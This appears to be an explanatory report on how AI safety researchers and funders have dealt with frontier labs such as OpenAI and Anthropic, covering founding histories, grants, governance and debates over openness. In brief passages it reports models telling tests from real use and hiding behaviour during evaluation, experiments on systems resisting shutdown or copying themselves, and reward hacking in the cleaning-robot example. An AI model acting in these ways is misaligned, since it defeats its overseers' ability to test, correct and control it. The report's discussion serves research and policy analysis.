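# How AI safety researchers have dealt with the frontier AI labs

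## Safety researchers, frontier labs and what counts as influence

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, institutes, funders and online forums concerned with preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. The two have overlapped since DeepMind's founding in 2010. Members of the safety community have started labs and worked in them, while others have tested the labs' models from outside or campaigned to stop frontier AI development altogether. They disagree about which of these approaches does any good, and much of the disagreement is about whether the community has ever changed what the labs do.

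Safety researchers' underlying fear is that people could lose control of advanced AI. Developers train a system towards a goal but cannot specify everything else they care about, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up everything within reach, including people, out of indifference rather than malice. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because humans might not be able to check the work fast enough.

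*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its writers judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited a series of experiments on systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves. Its writers wanted continuous monitoring of models with frontier hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

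The field separates capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from alignment research, which tries to make them do what their developers and users intend. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that capabilities researchers have to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something, even when someone tries to make it. A model that hides its behaviour during testing can make the alignment researchers' evidence unreliable.

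### Who makes up the field

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, began with a plan to build advanced AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013 it had taken its current name and turned to mathematical research on safety, and in 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development.

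Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024, gave the field much of its philosophy. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, does more of the public work of conferences, open letters and lobbying. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In December 2015, Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with $15 million to spend over ten years. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) reported that launch alongside OpenAI's, which came the same month with $1 billion in pledges, more than universities could match.

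Evaluators came later. An outside evaluator, such as the Berkeley nonprofit METR, tests or reviews a lab's models without being part of the lab. An embedded evaluator does the same job from inside, with access close to an employee's. Evaluators have plenty to do. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers and a single coder are a crude measure (the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%), but independent checking is clearly not routine.

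Most of these groups have at some point sought money from the same funder. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has given over $4 billion across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, and credits itself with having "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015. That overstates its role a little, since MIRI was already fifteen years old, but the money did expand the field. MIRI alone received $3.75 million in 2017 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

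The arguments mostly happen online. Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, in 2009, and many of MIRI's visiting fellows first came across the institute there. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that these pieces form one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student reads the forum, takes the career advice, joins a tech company and writes the next paper that the forum discusses. Members then carry the community's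 ideas into industry, academia and policy.

Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, has said the team began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and at 80,000 Hours, a careers site from the effective altruism movement. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the site's job board sent people concerned about AI catastrophe to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later even to Microsoft. Recruits tended to come from computer science, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Ahmed interviewed people in the field, found most of them very earnest, and noted that not all of them identified as effective altruists. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists a companion project with the same colleagues on what people who work on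 alignment do.

Ahmed is a critic who would rather see policymakers spend their time on present harms than on speculative ones, and the study covers four sites where a close-knit community would be easiest to find. Still, critics are not the only ones who describe a field with its own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. The career path is the important part of the study for the labs, because it shows that the field supplied them with people and ideas. A study of forums and prizes cannot measure whether a lab then behaved any differently.

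### Five labs and their first backers

| Lab | Year | Founders | Stated purpose | First money | Ties to the safety field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | About $2.25 million from Peter Thiel | Thiel funded MIRI; so did a later investor, Jaan Tallinn |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Advance AI to benefit humanity, free of the need for profit | $1 billion in pledges | MIRI was in talks with Altman and Brockman as the team formed |
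| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Build reliable, interpretable, steerable AI | $124 million, in a round that Tallinn led | Tallinn and Moskovitz among the first investors |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others | Understand the true nature of the universe | About $135 million by December 2023 | Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as adviser |
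| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Build safe superintelligence and no other product | $1 billion from venture investors | Sutskever had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence |

Every lab in the table has some tie to the field, but an adviser is a much weaker tie than a lead investor. DeepMind's case came first, and people often get it slightly wrong.

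From 2006 to 2012 MIRI ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Thiel, a technology investor, funded the conference. He also sat on MIRI's board of advisers and had matched $100,000 in donations to MIRI. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the conference, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. In August 2010 he gave a talk there on how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, as a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. The opening slide had DeepMind's logo in the corner, which was the company's first appearance in public.

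Hassabis spent the minute talking about chess, which Thiel loved, and why the bishop and the knight have such different strengths when they are nominally worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested. Business Insider, drawing on the *New York Times*, calls this DeepMind's first significant investment and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley.

Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who was matching donations to MIRI by the end of 2010, is often named with Thiel as a founding backer of DeepMind. In a forum comment, Tallinn called the sentence *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* "moderately misleading" because his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. The circle was small, though. When Tallinn debated MIRI's merits in 2011 with Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy,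 the other person on their first call was Dario Amodei, ten years before Anthropic was founded.

### Four grades of influence

Saying that safety researchers influenced the labs can refer to anything from a phrase in a press release to a cancelled product. This report uses its own scale, which ranks changes by how much a lab commits to them. From least to most commitment, a lab can adopt the field's language, use its research, write it into policy, or give up time, money or a release.

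The easiest way for a lab to respond to safety researchers is to adopt their language. OpenAI's founding announcement, which Conn (2015) republished in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, warned how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Safety researchers had been making that point for years, and OpenAI could repeat it without committing to anything.

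The standard example of a lab using the field's research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others, several of them alignment researchers, published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Some people in the field count it as capabilities research because, besides making the model better behaved, it made the model pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could sell it.

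A lab goes further when it writes the field's concerns into its own rules. A frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards the lab says it will require once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper sharply critical of the field, credits the field's thinking about catastrophic harm with shaping these documents, but objects that the companies designed them internally, without democratic deliberation. Where no law requires a lab to keep these commitments, they are voluntary, and the lab can rewrite them.

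Influence gets the highest grade when a lab gives something up. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but, citing the risk of misuse, published only a small version. It released the full model nine months later. This was a modest sacrifice, since OpenAI had no product to sell at the time. The largest sacrifice anyone now asks of the labs is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves.

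A high grade does not mean that the world became safer. A delay can be pointless, and well-chosen research can matter a great deal even when the lab gives up nothing for it.

### Would the lab have done it anyway?

The grades describe what a lab did but don't show whether safety researchers were the reason. Strictly, influence is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done if the researchers had stayed silent, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

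Dates can rule out influence if a lab adopted a safeguard before anyone asked for it, but they can't show that researchers caused the change. Suppose a group of researchers calls for a safeguard in March and a lab adopts it in September. The researchers may have persuaded the lab. Or the lab may have planned the safeguard since January, and the researchers may have called for it because friends at the lab had told them it was coming. Both may also have been reacting to the same alarming model, a Senate hearing, or a large customer's lawyers.

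It is also unclear how much safety researchers influenced DeepMind's first funding. Thiel had backed MIRI for years before backing Hassabis, and a London start-up was an unusual investment for him, so the safety connection may well have mattered. But the founders had their company and their plan before Thiel invested, and another investor might have funded them. *DeepMind and Google* adds that Hassabis has never explained why the investor had to be Thiel.

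The philosopher Émile P. Torres spent ten years in the movements around AI safety before turning against them. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all came out of a cluster of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres said that without those ideologies, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of task). If Torres is right, the field's largest effect on the labs was creating them.

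The biographies support Torres's argument about motive, but the "almost certainly" is much harder to defend. By 2015 deep learning was already beating older methods at recognising images and speech, and companies had strong commercial reasons to develop it further. *Transformer* points out that less than a decade ago training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips, so a university lab could in principle have made the breakthrough behind GPT. Without the futurists, the same technology might have come later, from other companies that talked less about extinction. In that case the futurists did have a real effect, but a smaller one than Torres claims.

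Some evidence is better than timing. Documents from the time may record why a lab decided as it did. Comparing the lab with a rival that has no ties to the field also helps. If the rival adopted the same safeguard in the same month, the field's persuasion probably was not decisive. A decision against a lab's commercial interest is also useful evidence because the lab must have had some other reason for it, though that reason may have been a regulator or a frightened board.

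Comparing a lab that has ties to the AI safety field with a rival that doesn't will understate the field's influence if the rival is copying the lab's practices. This could happen if Anthropic's "Race to the Top" works, since the idea is that one lab's good practices push its competitors to adopt them.

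## How safety researchers received OpenAI in 2015

OpenAI's launch is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what people said in public with what they thought in private. A lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman made the founders' emails public, and the head of MIRI later corrected his statement welcoming the company.

OpenAI's founders shared much of the safety researchers' worry but drew a different conclusion from it. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026) quotes Altman as saying, shortly before founding OpenAI, that AI could "lead to the end of the world". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he wrote that safety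 should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed five people to govern the technology, including Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. By November the plan was a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

Almost nobody in the safety field could have known about these emails in December 2015. Researchers had the launch statement, some interviews and, in a few cases, conversations with the founders.

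### MIRI's welcome and its correction

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had been talking with Altman and Greg Brockman while they assembled OpenAI's team. On launch day, 11 December, he wrote on MIRI's blog that both men were keen for AI to have a positive impact and that he looked forward to the two organisations working together. He said he was excited to see OpenAI "joining the space" and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as capabilities research.

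In November 2021 Soares struck that sentence out and explained two faults in it. It expressed only optimism, though as far as he could remember he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015. It was also ambiguous. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation that might also do a good amount of alignment research, but readers could think he hoped for plenty of both. That reading was awkward for MIRI, since many of its supporters thought faster capabilities research made a catastrophe more likely.

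The correction is good evidence that Soares's public welcome of OpenAI was warmer than he felt, but weaker evidence of how much warmer. He was recalling feelings from six years before, and opinion at MIRI had hardened since. In the year of the correction, Eliezer Yudkowsky was publicly describing OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. People tend to remember their old views as closer to their current ones, so Soares may have remembered more pessimism than he felt at the time. He didn't say why he had left it out of the 2015 post. He had reasons to be polite, since MIRI hoped to collaborate with OpenAI and was in the middle of a fundraiser, which the post advertised. He may also just have written a cheerful news roundup in a hurry. His correction doesn't establish that anyone else who welcomed OpenAI was hiding doubts.

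Public doubts about OpenAI were easy to find. On LessWrong, readers discussing the launch objected that publishing deep learning results would speed up AI in general without moving safety ahead of it. One complained that the founders didn't know what they were doing, and another replied that this was only a rude way of disagreeing with them. One of OpenAI's defenders argued that the field was short of talent rather than money, so the new funding would speed it up less than people feared. The same defender thought contact with MIRI might bring safety and capabilities research closer together. Another thought that such a large project had to talk about openness or everyone would see it as a grab for power. At least one reader responded to the launch by giving more money to MIRI. With these doubts already public, few people in the field would have been surprised if Soares had published his pessimism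 alongside his optimism.

### The argument over openness

Most early criticism was about OpenAI's promise to share its work. In the launch statement, which Conn reposted without comment, the founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise keep a bad actor in check.

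Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on the blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch, was the reply that most later critics cited. Alexander thought Levy and Altman were both arguing about who would use a superintelligent AI while assuming that using one would be the easy part. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing so that he can finish first. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build a large enough lead to have time for the testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes along, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

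Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would stop one group from hoarding power, but he doubted both conditions. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He argued from this that a small change in a brain can make an enormous difference to what it can do, and that AI might pass from animal to superhuman intelligence too quickly for anyone to test it along the way (a "hard takeoff"). He doubted that control would be easy because even Google Maps, after years of work, still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs, and a sufficiently capable AI might resist attempts to fix such errors.

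He also questioned whether openness was needed to prevent tyranny. If AI's power grew slowly, governments would notice a company becoming dangerous and could step in, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. If it grew too fast for governments to react, giving everyone the technology would be most reckless, because malicious people would get it too.

The weak step in this argument is the download, because Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer as well as the plans. In March 2016, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a related point in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected a slower takeoff because the first human-level AI would need so much computing, and he wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Later events have supported his view on computing. In an account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024)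 says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. Those requirements rule out most careless amateurs, but not careless governments or corporations.

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis sent it to Musk, in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis had his own interest in the matter. Three weeks earlier, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's whole founding team. Sutskever still took the argument seriously, and replied to Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it. He thought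 sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI's founders were already considering withholding some technology, so a safety argument probably did not change their minds in a fortnight. Altman had written in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to, and the bylaws he proposed in November were rules for withholding dangerous technology. When he told Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, he was already planning exceptions, so his public statement that month, like Soares's, was simpler than what he believed. At most, the critics may have encouraged the founders to be franker. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and OpenAI put this reservation into its Charter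 two years later.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gave the question of openness its most thorough treatment. It separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever has the AI to use it for the common good. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. But it makes the control problem harder, because competitors with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so the leader's margin shrinks. A lab with a working AI might need six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can stop to do that work if it has a year's lead, but if it has only a month's, stopping means letting someone less careful go first. The same problem arises if the safe version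 of the system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Bostrom was unconvinced that many AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from the same published code might all share a flaw. He added that competition among humans had done little to protect other hominid species. He did favour labs sharing their safety techniques and being open about their goals and how they govern themselves. He thought outside scrutiny might help safety more than capabilities, because developers get regular feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe.

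He also saw that publishing basic research might do little harm while advanced AI was still far away, so a lab could start open and close later. But a lab that keeps the right to close cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open. This describes Sutskever's plan fairly exactly. By keeping the option to stop publishing, OpenAI avoided the worst of Alexander's objection but gave up much of its protection against monopoly. Sutskever could say that OpenAI would share the benefits even if it kept the science to itself, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

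Safety researchers never agreed on how to view OpenAI. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that there was disagreement both within the community and outside it, and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

### Concrete problems

Researchers still worked together despite the argument over publishing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) proposed five research problems that its authors thought were ready for experiments. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

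"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, in which designers have one objective in mind and the system they build does something harmful and unexpected. Its main example was a robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward the robot only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision (reward hacking). It can't ask them about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). While learning, it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and it should notice when habits from the office are dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

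Even keeping the robot from breaking the vase is harder than it looks. Designers could penalise the robot for breaking it, but they can't list everything else it might damage. They could instead penalise any change from the room's initial state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from changing anything either. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Designers would then have to define doing nothing, which can't simply mean stopping, because a robot carrying a heavy box can do a lot of harm by suddenly stopping.

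In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought discussing it led to imprecise speculation. That made AI safety respectable among machine learning researchers who would never have read MIRI's work. On the scale of influence used here, the paper is a case of labs using the field's research, although only one author was at OpenAI, so it is as much evidence about Google as about OpenAI. Later critics thought the problems were still not concrete enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of them with real-world cases and examined what the original framework had missed.

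By March 2017, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had both moved to OpenAI as researchers. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports him saying that building AI as fast as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of an AI takeover.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. In March 2017, according to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it recommended $10 million a year for three years as general support, rather than for safety work alone. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director.

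Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. The partnership would let Open Philanthropy encourage alignment research, make it a more respectable career, and learn how the technology was developing. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on openness at the launch, but OpenAI had since said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

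The conflicts of interest were considerable. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, and also said it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two leading labs of the kind it wanted to work with. At least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI, so they were badly placed to judge it neutrally, though they may well have been right about it.

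The blogger Ben Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* in April 2017 that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to a lab with $1 billion behind it, and that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a leading safety funder. This was a reasonable guess at the time, but the $1 billion was mostly a pledge. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless". OpenAI says the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied roughly a fifth of the total.

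So OpenAI did need the money. That weakens the complaint about endorsement but strengthens the complaint that a safety funder was paying for a large share of a lab's capabilities research. Hoffman also argued, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that a credible rival would make DeepMind more dangerous by giving it someone to race against.

It is much harder to say what Karnofsky's seat achieved. Open Philanthropy had set itself a good test, which was whether the partnership would concretely change what OpenAI did. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant pointed out that it is hard to establish what any director has changed. The discussion also included a recollection that Altman had treated the seat as a friendly invitation, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. If that is right, Open Philanthropy might have got the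 same seat for less money. Karnofsky had left the board before it tried to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### MIRI asks the labs for their plans

By 2022 MIRI had become much blunter. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, writing up a point of Yudkowsky's with help from Soares, praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had published it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither lab had a plan, even a secret one.

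The plans did not have to be final or complete, and labs could keep the sensitive parts vague. MIRI mainly wanted each lab to write down its crucial assumptions in one place, where people could find the inconsistencies and argue about them. It would not accept a promise to build AGI first and be especially careful about safety afterwards.

Several readers of the EA Forum thought MIRI should have shown the labs a draft. One reader said they would be very surprised if the labs had done little strategic thinking, and thought it more likely that the labs had no agreed view or had not written one down. Bensinger replied that people should be free to discuss the labs' mistakes without clearing it with the labs first. He promised to publicise any reply from the labs, especially one that proved MIRI wrong.

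In March 2023, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which described research for scenarios ranging from alignment being easy to its being practically impossible. The same month, Rohin Shah and Krakovna, who had joined DeepMind, outlined the strategy of its alignment team, though MIRI had requested a company-wide plan. Yudkowsky also called for a halt to advanced AI development that month, and he and Soares were still campaigning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written with Sabien. The labs' documents came about three months after the challenge, but the timing doesn't show whether MIRI prompted them or whether Yudkowsky had been right that there was no plan. Either lab could have been writing down what it already thought.

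## The case for building or joining a safety-minded lab

Some people who disagreed with OpenAI about safety responded by starting another lab. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left too. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), at least nine colleagues joined them at Anthropic, which opened at the start of 2021.

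The founders knew a great deal about making AI more capable. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, it listed the team's earlier work, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," research on learning from human preferences, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the scaling laws. The scaling laws predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, so they gave every lab a reason to buy more computers.

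Investors sympathetic to the AI safety field funded Anthropic's start, but the company soon needed far more money than they had. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the first investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder concerned with long-term risks. In 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of its application to sell shares to the public. The first two rounds made up about half of one percent of that total.

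### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders expected ordinary investors to want things that were bad for safety, so their 2021 funding documents provided for a committee that became the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic explained that stockholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, which gives directors strong reasons to put profit first. But AI, it said, could badly hurt people who own no stock and have no contract with the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. That form doesn't make directors answer to the public, so the founders wanted an independent body that could choose and remove directors.

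The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors but pays them nothing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that under the original schedule they would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than everyday business, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

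In practice the Trust is weaker than this sounds. Its appointees became a majority of the seven-member board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. The LessWrong writer loops wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, and complained that Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust.

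The October filing gives the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They can use it to elect every director the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. So the structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want quicker profits, but poorly against its own founders.

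The trustees' expertise has changed too. In October 2026 the Trust had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left for a senior job at Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anyone who backs Anthropic because they expect it to act safely is mostly trusting the founders.

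### The Race to the Top

Like Altman in 2015, Dario Amodei thinks stopping AI is infeasible, but his strategy depends less on building it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the purpose of the Race to the Top is to change what the other labs do, not to hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The argument starts from the premise that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. But several companies can build powerful AI, so a lab that was careful only with its own models would leave most of the danger in place, and it has to make its rivals more careful too.

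Publishing safety methods is the simplest way to do that, because rivals can copy them. A lab can also publish what it learns about the risks, so that governments and the public can oversee the whole industry better. Amodei's most distinctive idea, though, is to use recruitment.

Suppose Anthropic starts publishing its tests for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei says he asks every such recruit to "tell the companies you turned down" why. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work even on a rival that doesn't care about safety, as long as it wants to hire the same people. Amodei has sometimes seen customers and the media put similar pressure on rivals.

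Independent reporting supports the first half of this. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic was the main beneficiary as AI staff moved towards companies that took risks seriously, and Jan Leike had just joined it from OpenAI. The second half depends heavily on Amodei's word. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an obvious interest in people believing him. Rivals may also become interested in a practice without adopting it. The easiest way for them to try to win back recruits is to talk about safety more. Supporters usually cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, after which OpenAI and DeepMind wrote similar ones.

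Recruits can only reward what they can see, so the method should work better for published policies than for how carefully a lab guards its models. It also works only if enough sought-after people care about safety. If those people all end up at Anthropic, its rivals may stop trying to attract them.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a frontier lab can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. He compared this with a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to improve the lives of hens. Activists had been handing out leaflets in favour of veganism and hoping for a ban on factory farming. They did far better by asking companies to buy only cage-free eggs, because companies could afford to agree. Companies kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. Similarly, a safety-minded lab can show its rivals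 that a safeguard is affordable by running a competitive business with it. Karnofsky accepts that this improves the situation without making it good, and thinks that getting the risk really low would take government rules.

#### Would the others slow down?

The most common complaint about Anthropic is that its competition makes other companies hurry. People who say this often picture AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to go slower but is afraid to do so alone. Joining such a race would be wrong for the same reason littering is, because everyone would be better off if nobody did it.

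Karnofsky thinks this picture is mistaken. Many of the people racing don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they would accept them for a chance at the most successful business in history. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would recruit more easily. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome the slower pace, but thinks losing safety-minded people from the labs would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

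The strongest part of the case for a safety-minded lab is a prediction about how other people would behave. If rivals are as eager as Karnofsky says, Anthropic adds little to the speed of the race. But rivals that eager and unworried will adopt safety measures only when those require almost no sacrifice or help with hiring. So the more someone accepts his defence of competing, the less they should expect from the Race to the Top when safety requires large sacrifices.

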